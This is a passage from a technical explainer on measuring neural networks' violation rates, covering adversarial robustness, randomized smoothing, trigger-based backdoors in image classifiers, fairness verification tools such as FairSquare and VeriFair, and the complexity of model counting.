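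The violation rate has also been useful in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which action to take. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) calls it the adversarial rate. In the paper's simplest task, a network must cross a grid of cells, and the property forbids moving towards an obstacle that the sensors detect. The 25 trained networks had no collisions in tests of about 120,000 actions each, but their violation rates were between 0.05% and 0.09%.

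The results of Corsi and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that verification can find violations that extensive random sampling misses. At a rate of 0.05%, 120,000 inputs drawn evenly from the region would have produced about 60 violations, so sampling the region directly would probably have found some too. The tests produced none, presumably because the situations that arise while crossing the grid are not spread evenly over the region. For the same reason, the rate overstates how often these networks cause collisions in ordinary use.

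In a harder task, a wheeled robot has to reach a target without a map, using 15 distance readings. Corsi and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds. All five reached the target in 94–98% of runs and collided in 1–2%, but their violation rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.8%. When the researchers started the robot near each network's own violating inputs, collisions rose to 17–23%. When they tested four of the networks near the violating inputs of the fifth, collisions stayed at 1–3%. An adversarial example for one network was therefore a poor predictor of where the others would fail.

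Success rate did not reliably indicate violation rate either. Among four robots trained with a different algorithm, the two with the highest success rate, 98%, also had the highest violation rates, 6.5% and 4.5%. The robot with the lowest violation rate, 1.0%, succeeded in 96% of runs.

These differences between seeds also matter for the digit experiment, because the highest rate among the first five robots was 3.5 times the lowest, a larger gap than any between the four digit designs at the same number of flips. Baluta and colleagues trained only one plain network per design, so even exact counts would be better evidence about those four networks than about the designs. Corsi and colleagues averaged the rates of four networks of each size and found that larger networks had higher rates, rising from 1.69% for two layers of 32 neurons to 4.59% for six layers of 256. They suggest preferring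 small networks for safety-critical tasks, but rates varied so much within each size that only the largest networks clearly differ from the rest.

### Checking a repair

Engineers can also use the rate to check whether retraining has worked. Corsi and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds violating inputs, starts new training episodes near them and repeats. This method may not reduce the total number of violations. When they compared snapshots from the end of single training runs on the grid task, the unsafe parts of the region moved from one snapshot to the next, although performance hardly changed. Retraining that removes violations in one part of the region could therefore create others elsewhere.

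A new count over the whole region would include the new violations that a test on the original counterexamples would miss. Corsi and colleagues also propose making a low violation rate one of the objectives of training. They warn that existing algorithms for training under such constraints give guarantees only on average, so they may overlook small groups of violating inputs that an attacker could exploit.

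## Does a low violation rate protect against an attacker who searches for the exceptions?

An attacker who can search every image within a certain distance of the original needs only one that fails, whether failures fill half of that region or a trillionth of it. Baluta and colleagues raise this objection in their 2020 paper on PROVERO. They grant that, against such an attacker, the distance to the nearest failure may be the only number that matters.

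Of Baluta's two classifiers from the previous section, f₂ has the lower violation rate, but its nearest failure is closer to the original input than f₁'s. An attacker who can change the input enough to reach f₂'s nearest failure but not f₁'s can defeat only f₂, so f₁ is the better choice against an attacker limited to small changes. An attacker who can also reach f₁'s nearest failure can defeat both. Random noise spread over the whole region causes more errors in f₁, so f₂ is the better choice against noise.

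### How far a lower rate moves the nearest failure

The simplest case is a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, as in a linear classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this case to relate the error rate in noise to the distance to the nearest failure, with a formula they credit to earlier work by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues.

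Take an image at distance d from the boundary and add Gaussian noise, which changes each of its n numbers by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds d:

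μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For σ = 0.1, the formula gives these distances:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.00 |

Cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only about doubles the distance to the nearest failure. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, where n is 150,528. Even at one error in a million, the nearest failure is therefore about 80 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. This is because the noise spreads over 150,528 directions, nearly all of which run alongside the boundary, while an attacker moves directly towards it.

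Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest failure with PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that changes the image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. For most images, the distance to that failure was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with failures further away than predicted. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, the relationship between noise level and distance did not hold, because training had improved the classifier's resistance to small changes but not to noise.

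The fit was observed in particular networks, and the theorem behind it, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, guarantees less. For a boundary of any shape, if the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. The inequality does not limit the distance from the original image to the nearest failure. For a CIFAR-10 image with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, that distance could in principle be almost zero or about 5.7.

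One of Ford and colleagues' examples shows how far off the prediction can be. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts that boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aiming for the same label succeeded at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, with "indri", a kind of lemur. If a boundary that close were flat, the model would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Ford and colleagues don't report how many copies got that label, but if it was far fewer, the error rate under noise was a poor guide to how close the nearest error was.

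A low violation rate on realistic inputs may be even weaker evidence about the unrealistic ones that an attacker can construct. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited data. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when the attack could use only images of the kind that the task produces.

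### Adversarial hardness

The distance to the nearest failure is the right measure against a capable attacker, but it is hard to compute. An attack gives only an upper limit, since a better attack might find a closer failure, and a verifier gives only a lower limit, if it finishes. In the PROVERO experiments, the verifier ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. PROVERO, which only runs the network on random inputs, reached a verdict in more than 98% of cases. The gap has since narrowed, because α,β-CROWN can prove some properties of a network as large as VGGNet-16. Still, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) points out that sampling works on any network, while yes-or-no verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

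Baluta and colleagues therefore propose a distance that they can measure by sampling. They call the violation rate around an image its adversarial density. The image's adversarial hardness is the largest perturbation at which this density stays below a threshold, which they set at 0.1%. They find it by repeating the PROVERO test at different perturbation sizes. The test allows a tolerance of another 0.1%, so a "yes" means that the density is at most 0.2%, with 99% confidence.

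On a flat boundary, hardness would be a perfect substitute for the nearest distance. Gaussian noise reaches an error rate of 0.1% when σ is d/3.09, so doubling d doubles the noise that the image can withstand. To see how close real networks come to this, Baluta and colleagues computed the hardness of 25 images on each of 38 networks and correlated it with the smallest successful change that two attacks found. The attacks were PGD, which they ran with a limit on the change to any pixel, and C&W (named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner), which looks for the shortest change in straight-line distance. The correlation averaged 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for C&W, but it varied widely:

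| Network | Correlation with PGD | Correlation with C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers, the strongest case | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Digits, convBig, DiffAI training | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Digits, convSmall, DiffAI training | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Digits, skip, DiffAI training | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Digits, convSuper, DiffAI training | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
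| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Hardness has a correlation below 0.7 with C&W on seven of the 33 digit networks, all trained with either DiffAI, a method that makes robustness easier to prove, or adversarial training. Hardness is thus least reliable on defended networks, whose resistance to attack engineers most want to know. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training moves a network away from the flat-boundary prediction. Baluta and colleagues call every correlation significant at the 1% level, but with only 25 images, a correlation of 0.39 is not.

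Baluta and colleagues suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks, but the correlations only support comparing images within a single network. Images with greater hardness tend to need larger attacks on that network. However, a network with greater average hardness than another could still have failures closer to the original images.

### Randomized smoothing

The violation rate does limit what an attacker can do against one defence, randomized smoothing, which is the vote over noisy copies described in the previous section. The noise is Gaussian, and an ordinary network (the base classifier) labels each copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if the base classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, no change to the input shorter than −σΦ⁻¹(μ) can make the smoothed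 classifier give a wrong answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The expression is the same as for the flat boundary, but here it holds for any base classifier. Moving the input by a distance r raises the error rate most when the boundary is flat and the move goes straight towards it. The new rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ), which reaches one half when r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For any other boundary, the move must be at least as long to raise the rate to one half. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the guarantee covers every change shorter than 0.23. In practice μ is estimated from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee is probably sound but not certain.

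This is why Baluta and colleagues would choose f₂ as a base classifier despite its closer failure. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. Without smoothing, f₂ still has the closer failure, and smoothing requires running the network many times for every answer.

Lowering the error rate extends the guarantee slowly, since even a rate of one in a million protects only up to 0.48. Raising σ extends it faster as long as the error rate stays low, but keeping it low is difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of up to σ = 0.15, and it still mislabelled 22.5% of test images with noise of that size.

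Outside the guaranteed distance, the violation rate can stay low without offering the same protection. Baluta and colleagues tested PixelDP, another defence that adds noise, on 25 images. At five times the distance PixelDP guarantees, PROVERO still certified a violation rate of at most 2%, allowing for its tolerance. Random changes of that size would seldom cause an error, but an attacker might well find one that does.

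### Training against noise and training against attacks

Many failures occur without an attacker, such as when sensor noise or blur from vibration degrades a camera image. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, considers the probability of failure under random changes a more practical measure than the worst case. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly calls adversarial training overly conservative and proposes training for robustness to most changes instead of all.

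*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack is AutoAttack, a strong attack that combines several others.

| Training | Correct on clean images | Still correct under noise | Correct under attack |
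|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| Robust to most changes (Robey and colleagues' method) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The network trained with random noise has a violation rate below 1%, yet AutoAttack defeats it on every image. Testing with a single attack can also be misleading. The network trained with Robey and colleagues' method classified 33.45% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack but none under C&W.

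Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training lowers the violation rate "for free", while training for a low rate does little against attacks. The second claim is well supported, but the first depends on how they count. The noise column includes only images that the network labels correctly without noise, and adversarial training leaves fewer of those. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both with and without noise, which is about 93% for the network trained with noise and 84% for the adversarially trained one. Training with noise is therefore clearly better for an engineer who expects only mild noise. If the noise is four times as large, adversarial training does better, at about 80% compared with 66%.

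*PRBench* also cautiously suggests that separate training methods for the violation rate may have little practical use. A later result counts against this when noise is heavy. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on randomly drawn adversarial examples and give less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, their ResNet-18 stayed correct on 59.78% of inputs at the highest noise level, compared with 46.90% after standard adversarial training. At the lowest noise level, the gain was only 1.5 percentage points.

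The method makes networks less resistant to attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share classified correctly under the heaviest noise from 77.03% to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy against PGD from 45.80% to 32.53%. The random way of generating the examples is a more likely cause of this drop than the paper's explanation, the lower weight on extreme examples, because a version without that weighting scored slightly worse, at 32.15%.

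### Failures behind a trigger

A hidden trigger is the clearest case of a low violation rate that offers no protection. Suppose an attacker has trained a network to give a chosen label whenever a patch of 3 × 3 pixels has one exact set of colours. The patch contains 27 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so a random image has the right patch with probability 256⁻²⁷, or about 10⁻⁶⁵. Even if the network failed on every image with the trigger, these failures would add only about 10⁻⁶⁵ to the violation rate over all images, and no feasible number of random tests would find one.

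The overall rate is the product of two numbers, the chance that an input contains the trigger and the chance of failure if it does. An attacker makes the first equal to 1 by adding the trigger, so only the second matters. Measuring it requires an input region where every image contains the trigger. The rest of each image should vary as real images do, because the trojan experiment showed that results on static can differ greatly from results on recognisable digits.

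Restricting the region in this way requires knowing the trigger, or at least having a guess to test. A proof of local robustness doesn't remove that difficulty, because the triggered image lies outside the region it usually covers. That region allows only a slight change to each pixel, while the trigger may change nine pixels completely. A verifier could find an unknown trigger only if the region allowed large changes to some patch, and such regions are much harder to verify.

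### Noise, guesswork and search

The violation rate is linked to the worst case because it depends on an input distribution, which an attacker can choose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define a conservative measure as the lowest probability of a correct answer under any noise distribution in a chosen set. They prove that this measure is at most the probability under any one distribution in the set and at least the worst-case robustness. If the set contains every distribution, the measure equals worst-case robustness, because one of the distributions puts all its weight on a failing input, if one exists.

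For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the network stayed correct 99.30% of the time under uniform noise and on 6.33% of images under PGD. Wang and colleagues then trained a small model to generate damaging noise, which reduced the 99.30% to between 86.51% and 95.01%, depending on what information the model could use to generate the noise. These figures probably still overstate the network's accuracy under the worst noise distribution, because the search evidently didn't find it. Noise that can adapt to the image can also ignore it, so the worst adaptive noise should do at least as much damage as the worst noise that ignores the image. But the adaptive noise found by the search left the network correct 95.01% of the time, against 91.10% for noise that ignored the image.

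The right measure therefore depends on how the inputs arise. If engineers know how a sensor's noise behaves, the violation rate under that noise predicts how often the system will fail. If they know the noise only roughly, the conservative measure is safer, provided the search for bad distributions is thorough.

Wang and colleagues say the violation rate μ also covers unsophisticated attackers, who try random noise. Such an attacker succeeds at least once in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. With 1,000 tries, the probability is 63% at a violation rate of 0.1% but only 0.1% at a rate of one in a million. A low rate therefore protects against such attackers, especially if the system limits the number of tries.

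A low violation rate does not protect against an attacker who can follow the network's gradient or otherwise search for failures. Stopping that attacker requires a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure, which can come from a yes-or-no proof or from randomized smoothing. The violation rate can still expose a defence that doesn't work. Ford and colleagues tested six published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had appeared to stop attacks only because they prevented the attacks from following the gradient. None of the six reduced errors in Gaussian noise, so this test would have cast doubt on them without any attack.

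## What does the violation rate show about bias that one unequal pair does not?

Suppose a network predicts that a man earns more than $50,000 a year and that a woman with an otherwise identical record does not. The pair proves that the network's output sometimes depends on sex. It does not show how often this happens or whether the network usually favours men. Nor does it show whether the network predicts high earnings for a larger share of men than of women, which is the comparison used in another common definition of fairness.

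### Pairs and approval rates

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar results. In its simplest form, two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, must receive the same prediction. If z stands for the rest of a person's record, the property is f(z, female) = f(z, male) for every z. A verifier can check it by running two copies of the network on the same z, one with each value. A counterexample is a pair of people, and the violation rate is the share of pairs with unequal predictions:

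violation rate = P[ f(z, female) ≠ f(z, male) ]

Group fairness compares approval rates. Its most common form, demographic parity, sets a minimum γ for their ratio:

P[yes | disadvantaged group] / P[yes | advantaged group] ≥ γ

If a network approves 45% of women and 60% of men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75, which is below the usual minimum of 0.8. No single input or pair of inputs can be a counterexample to the requirement that the ratio be at least 0.8, because even a fair network rejects some women and approves some men. The answer is still yes or no, but a verifier has to measure or bound both approval probabilities to reach it.

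A program can satisfy individual fairness and still fail demographic parity. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* gives the example of a hiring program that makes an offer to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. The program does not use the applicant's sex, so a man and a woman with the same college and experience always receive the same result. In the assumed population, college ranks average 25 for both sexes, but men average 15 years of experience and women 10. With the spreads given in the paper, 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women receive offers, a ratio of 0.86. If the program required more than ten years of experience instead of five, the shares would be 84.5% and 51.1%, and the ratio would fall to 0.61.

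Equal opportunity, another form of group fairness, compares approval rates only among qualified people. If "qualified" means having more than ten years of experience, both versions of the program make offers to every qualified applicant, so the ratio is exactly 1. Whether the stricter version passes depends on the definition of fairness. Equal opportunity may seem the more reasonable test here, but someone has to decide who is qualified, and a biased definition of "qualified" would bias the result.

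### The four-fifths rule

The minimum of 0.8 comes from US employment law. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. This does not make the procedure illegal, but, as Mondaq explains, the employer must then conduct a formal study to show that the procedure is related to the job. Verification can establish the ratio, but it cannot show whether a hiring criterion measures what the job requires.

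The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines and the EEOC's other interpretations rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act's disparate impact provisions, which cover practices that disadvantage a group even unintentionally. The federal government's personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review says final action is planned for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027, and notes that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines.

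Rescinding the Guidelines would not repeal the provisions. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) calls traditional civil rights law one of the few tools for holding employers accountable when automated hiring systems violate workers' rights. The Supreme Court may also affect the outcome, since Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate-impact liability is on its way there. These legal developments don't change the mathematics, because γ can be any number. Several of the studies below use 0.85.

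### Four networks that predict income

The 2019 study by Baluta and colleagues that counted adversarial images and trojans also measured individual fairness. The researchers trained their four network designs on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 census records with 14 attributes, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They grouped numerical attributes such as age into ranges and encoded each record in 66 bits. They then changed one protected attribute at a time and used NPAQ to estimate, over all possible profiles, how often the prediction stayed the same, rose or fell:

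| Change | Design | Same | Rises | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 1 | 89.22% | 0.00% | 10.78% | 100.00% |
| | 2 | 76.59% | 4.09% | 20.07% | 100.75% |
| | 3 | 72.50% | 4.37% | 21.93% | 98.80% |
| | 4 | 81.79% | 3.81% | 13.75% | 99.35% |
| Female to male | 1 | 89.17% | 9.13% | 2.07% | 100.37% |
| | 2 | 74.94% | 18.69% | 6.58% | 100.21% |
| | 3 | 80.04% | 9.34% | 12.11% | 101.49% |
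| | 4 | 83.86% | 5.84% | 10.19% | 99.89% |
| White to Black | 1 | 84.87% | 5.57% | 9.16% | 99.60% |
| | 2 | 79.82% | 14.34% | 8.63% | 102.79% |
| | 3 | 78.23% | 6.24% | 18.58% | 103.05% |
| | 4 | 82.21% | 5.84% | 10.35% | 98.40% |

A yes-or-no verifier would return SAT for all twelve rows. The counts show that the prediction changes for about 11% to 28% of profiles, with an average of 19%. Baluta and colleagues conclude that most of their networks have a "fairness score" below 81%, which slightly overstates the result because only Designs 2 and 3 score below 81%.

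The direction of the bias differs between networks. Changing a profile from female to male raises predicted income more often than it lowers it in Designs 1 and 2, but lowers it more often in Designs 3 and 4. Changing a profile from White to Black mostly lowers the prediction, except in Design 2. The direction is the same in all four designs only for marital status, where changing a profile to divorced lowers predicted income much more often than it raises it.

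A single unequal pair does not reliably show which sex a network favours overall. Design 1 favours men overall, but about 18% of its unequal pairs favour the woman. In Design 3, which favours women overall, about 44% favour the man. A verifier could easily return one of these pairs, which would suggest the opposite of the network's overall bias.

NPAQ's guarantee is too loose to confirm most of these directions. Confirming one requires the counts of rises and falls to differ by a factor of more than 3.24, and they do in only five of the twelve rows: all four for marital status, and Design 1 for sex. Even in those five rows, 80% confidence in each count guarantees only 60% confidence that both are within their ranges.

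The actual errors are probably much smaller, judging by the three counts that the researchers repeated (the rises for Design 2 in this table). If all the counts are accurate to within a factor of 1.1, all twelve directions are correct. The totals differ from 100% because NPAQ estimates each share separately, but they stay between 98% and just over 103%, which is some further reassurance. This mainly checks the largest share, since a large relative error in a small share would hardly affect the total.

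The paper's table is more reliable than its discussion, which contains two errors. The discussion describes divorce as moving predictions from low to high income, but the table shows mostly the reverse. It also names Design 2 as the exception on race but includes it, instead of Design 3, among the three networks that follow the general pattern. A separate set of counts, which the paper labels as changes from low to high income, matches the table's column of rises and so makes clear what the columns mean. The preprint by Baluta and colleagues defines the two directions the other way round, so the published version is the better reference.

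Unequal treatment of pairs can cancel out in the approval rates. If men and women had the same distribution of all other attributes, the difference between their approval rates would equal the rises minus the falls. With the study's equal weights, the difference is 7.1 percentage points in men's favor in Design 1 and 2.8 points in women's favor in Design 3. Design 3 therefore has the smaller gap, even though it gives unequal predictions to about twice as many pairs.

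### Proving that a ratio is high enough

In real populations, men and women differ in other attributes too, so a verifier needs a model of the population to calculate approval rates. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) describes how to prove or disprove that a decision-making program is fair relative to such a model. The model is a small program that generates random people and may, for example, give one group more years of experience on average.

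Bounds on the approval rates can be enough for a proof. Suppose a verifier has established that a network approves between 44% and 46% of women and between 58% and 62% of men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's must then lie between 0.44/0.62 = 0.71 and 0.46/0.58 = 0.79, so the network fails a test that requires a ratio of at least 0.8. If the range included 0.8, the verifier would have to tighten the bounds and try again.

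FairSquare, the tool introduced in *Quantifying Program Bias*, encodes the population model and the decision program as one logical formula. The people who belong to a given group and receive a "yes" then form a region in a space with one dimension per attribute. The region can have a complicated shape, but the probability of a box is easy to calculate. FairSquare therefore uses a constraint solver to find boxes that fit inside the region without overlapping, and adds up their probabilities to get a lower bound on the region's probability. It gets an upper bound by subtracting the probabilities of non-overlapping boxes outside the region from 1. As the tool finds more boxes, the bounds converge.

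The paper's example is a program that hires applicants who attended a top-five college or have enough experience relative to their college's rank. It never uses ethnicity, but minority applicants in the population model attend colleges ranked five places lower on average. FairSquare proved that the ratio of minority to majority hiring rates was below the required 0.9. The researchers then multiplied the weight on experience by five, which made college rank matter less, and the tool proved that the ratio was above 0.9. This showed that the repair worked for the whole modelled population, which checking a few applicants could not have shown.

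FairSquare is slow even on tiny networks. Boetius and colleagues compared it with their own tool, PV, which also bounds probabilities by dividing the inputs into boxes but uses calculations that take much less compute. The 18 test problems combined three networks with at most two hidden neurons, three population models, and two definitions of group fairness, one for everyone and one for qualified people only. PV solved each problem within a minute. FairSquare failed to solve four within 15 minutes. On the 14 that both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

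Boetius and colleagues then built a harder test, MiniACSIncome, from about 100,000 records in a 2018 US census survey. The networks use between one and eight attributes to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the property being checked is demographic parity between the sexes. Four attributes allow 38,000 possible people, and eight allow 2.4 billion. On a ten-year-old processor, PV finished in under 30 minutes for networks of ten neurons with up to seven attributes, but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight.

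Running time depended far more on the number of attributes than on the size of the network. With four attributes, PV's time hardly changed for networks of up to 10,000 neurons. This may not hold for other tasks, because the larger networks were no more accurate and may have learned equally simple rules. With eight attributes, a modern graphics processor could probably run a ten-neuron network on every possible person. A method like PV is needed more when attributes are continuous or there are too many combinations to list.

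Sampling is the only practical approach among these for much larger networks. VeriFair, the tool from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, tested a network with about 16 million parameters that recognises sketches of dogs. The test was for equal opportunity, which required the network to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as those drawn by Americans. The network failed, with a ratio of about 0.59. VeriFair took only about ten minutes to reach this answer, with an error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰.

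That tiny error probability accounts only for chance in VeriFair's random sampling, not for flaws in the population model. That model consisted of two other neural networks that generated the sketches, one trained on American drawings of dogs and the other on drawings from elsewhere. If the second network produced less recognisable dogs, some of the gap would come from that network rather than from the classifier being tested.

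### People who cannot exist

The income study gives equal weight to every profile, including many that describe impossible people. The published counts imply about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs of profiles for sex alone, compared with fewer than 50,000 real records. The attribute for a person's relationship to the rest of the household has six equally weighted values, including "husband" and "wife", so a third of all profiles have one of these two. A third of the pairs that differ in sex therefore include a female husband or a male wife. These combinations hardly ever occur in the data, so the networks had almost no examples to learn from, and their predictions for such people may be close to arbitrary. This could be why being male appears to lower predicted income in Designs 3 and 4.

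Researchers can exclude impossible profiles by adding conditions to the property. Baluta and colleagues already do this for meaningless codes. Race has five categories in the dataset but is stored in three bits, which allow eight values, so they exclude the three unused ones. They could exclude female husbands in the same way. But such conditions remove only the profiles someone thought to exclude, and a rare but possible profile still counts as much as a common one.

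A population model gives common profiles more weight, but it can also generate impossible people. In the FairSquare test, age, education and capital gains follow bell curves with no limits, so some of the generated people have negative ages. Boetius and colleagues repeated the test with realistic limits. The largest of the three networks had satisfied demographic parity under all three population models, but it failed under two of them with the limits, so the earlier agreement between the models depended partly on impossible people.

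Even a realistic population model may describe the wrong people, because the four-fifths rule concerns those who apply for a particular job, and applicants can differ greatly from the national population in a census. An employer with enough records could fit the model to its own applicants. VeriFair can also run on real applicants as they arrive, without a population model, but a biased system could then be in use for some time before VeriFair detects the bias.

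### Withholding the attribute

Removing the protected attribute from a network's inputs is an easy way to reduce the violation rate for individual fairness to zero, because the network then receives identical inputs for two people who differ only in that attribute. Boetius and colleagues therefore consider this version of individual fairness insufficient, and they point to earlier research which found that withholding the attribute can even be harmful.

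The remaining attributes can still reveal one that has been removed. If the income networks no longer received a person's sex, all the pairs in that part of the table would have equal predictions, but "husband" and "wife" would still identify the sex of many married people. College rank is a similar proxy in the FairSquare example. A violation rate of zero is therefore good evidence that the network does not use the attribute directly, but it does not show whether the network uses proxies for it.

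One reply is to define similarity more broadly. Baluta and colleagues suggest comparing people whose other attributes are close but not identical, which could include pairs that differ in both sex and a proxy for it. The definition in *Quantifying Program Bias* allows this, because it measures how often two similar people receive the same result and lets the user define "similar". VeriFair's version instead compares two people drawn independently from the population and allows their results to differ if the people are different enough. Most random pairs have little in common, so a network could pass this test easily while treating nearly identical people unequally.

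A more direct reply is to measure group fairness as well, because approval rates include the effect of every proxy. But demographic parity can also miss bias. A network that approved the best-qualified half of men and the least-qualified half of women would have a ratio of approval rates of exactly 1. Equal opportunity would expose this bias, and so would counting pairs if the network uses sex as an input. Group measures and pair counts detect different problems, so a network should pass both.

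### Subgroups

The overall violation rate can be low even when the rate in a small group is high. Suppose 2% of pairs receive unequal predictions, and all of them involve people over 60, who make up 4% of the population. Then half the pairs in that age group receive unequal predictions. The 2% figure is correct, but a 65-year-old applicant who relied on it would greatly underestimate their risk of unequal treatment.

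Ratios of approval rates can hide even more bias. For example, a population might have equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and a network might approve all the White women and Black men and nobody else. It would approve half of each sex and half of each race, so the ratio would be 1 for both sex and race, even though the network rejected every Black woman and every White man.

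The remedy is to check each subgroup separately. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* extends demographic parity to several minority groups by requiring each group's approval rate to be at least 1 − c times the majority's, where c is the permitted shortfall:

P[yes | group m] / P[yes | majority] ≥ 1 − c, for every group m

This would catch the network above if Black women were one of the listed groups. But the list can become very long, since five attributes with five values each define 3,125 combinations. Sampling small groups also takes many draws. VeriFair draws people from the whole population and discards those outside the group it is checking. It kept about one in five in the FairSquare tests, but it would keep only one in a thousand for a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. A model that generates members of the group directly would avoid discarding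 people, but fitting one requires enough data about people who may be rare in the records.

A yes-or-no proof of individual fairness avoids the problem. If no pair in the input region receives unequal predictions, no pair in any subgroup does either, including subgroups nobody thought to check.

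## Why is counting counterexamples harder than finding one, and how do solvers do it?

An exact count of counterexamples also settles whether a property holds, because it holds if and only if the count is 0. Counting is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds, as Baluta points out. Theoretical results suggest that exact counting is much harder, while approximate counting is only somewhat harder given a good solver for the decision problem. NPAQ and its successors take advantage of this by running such a solver many times.

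### NP and #P

Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how the time needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. They call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a network breaks a property somewhere on a finite grid of inputs is an NP problem, because a counterexample is such evidence and checking it takes one run of the network.

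A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The classic example is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula made of clauses joined by AND, where each clause is an OR of variables and negated variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes the formula true.

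#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that consist of counting the solutions to an NP problem. In 1979, Leslie Valiant proved that counting a formula's satisfying assignments is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, illustrate the two tasks with the formula (p OR NOT q) AND (q OR NOT p). The answer to the yes-or-no question is yes. The count is 2, because the formula is true when p and q are both 1 and when they are both 0.

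Counting can be hard even where finding a solution is trivial. Consider an OR of ANDs:

(p AND q) OR (p AND r) OR (q AND r)

Making any one bracket true satisfies the whole formula, so setting p and q to 1 is enough. Counting is harder because the brackets overlap. Each bracket is true for two of the eight assignments, but all three are true when p, q and r are all 1. Adding the three counts gives six, which includes that shared assignment three times, so the correct count is four. With hundreds of brackets, there are far too many possible overlaps to correct for one by one.

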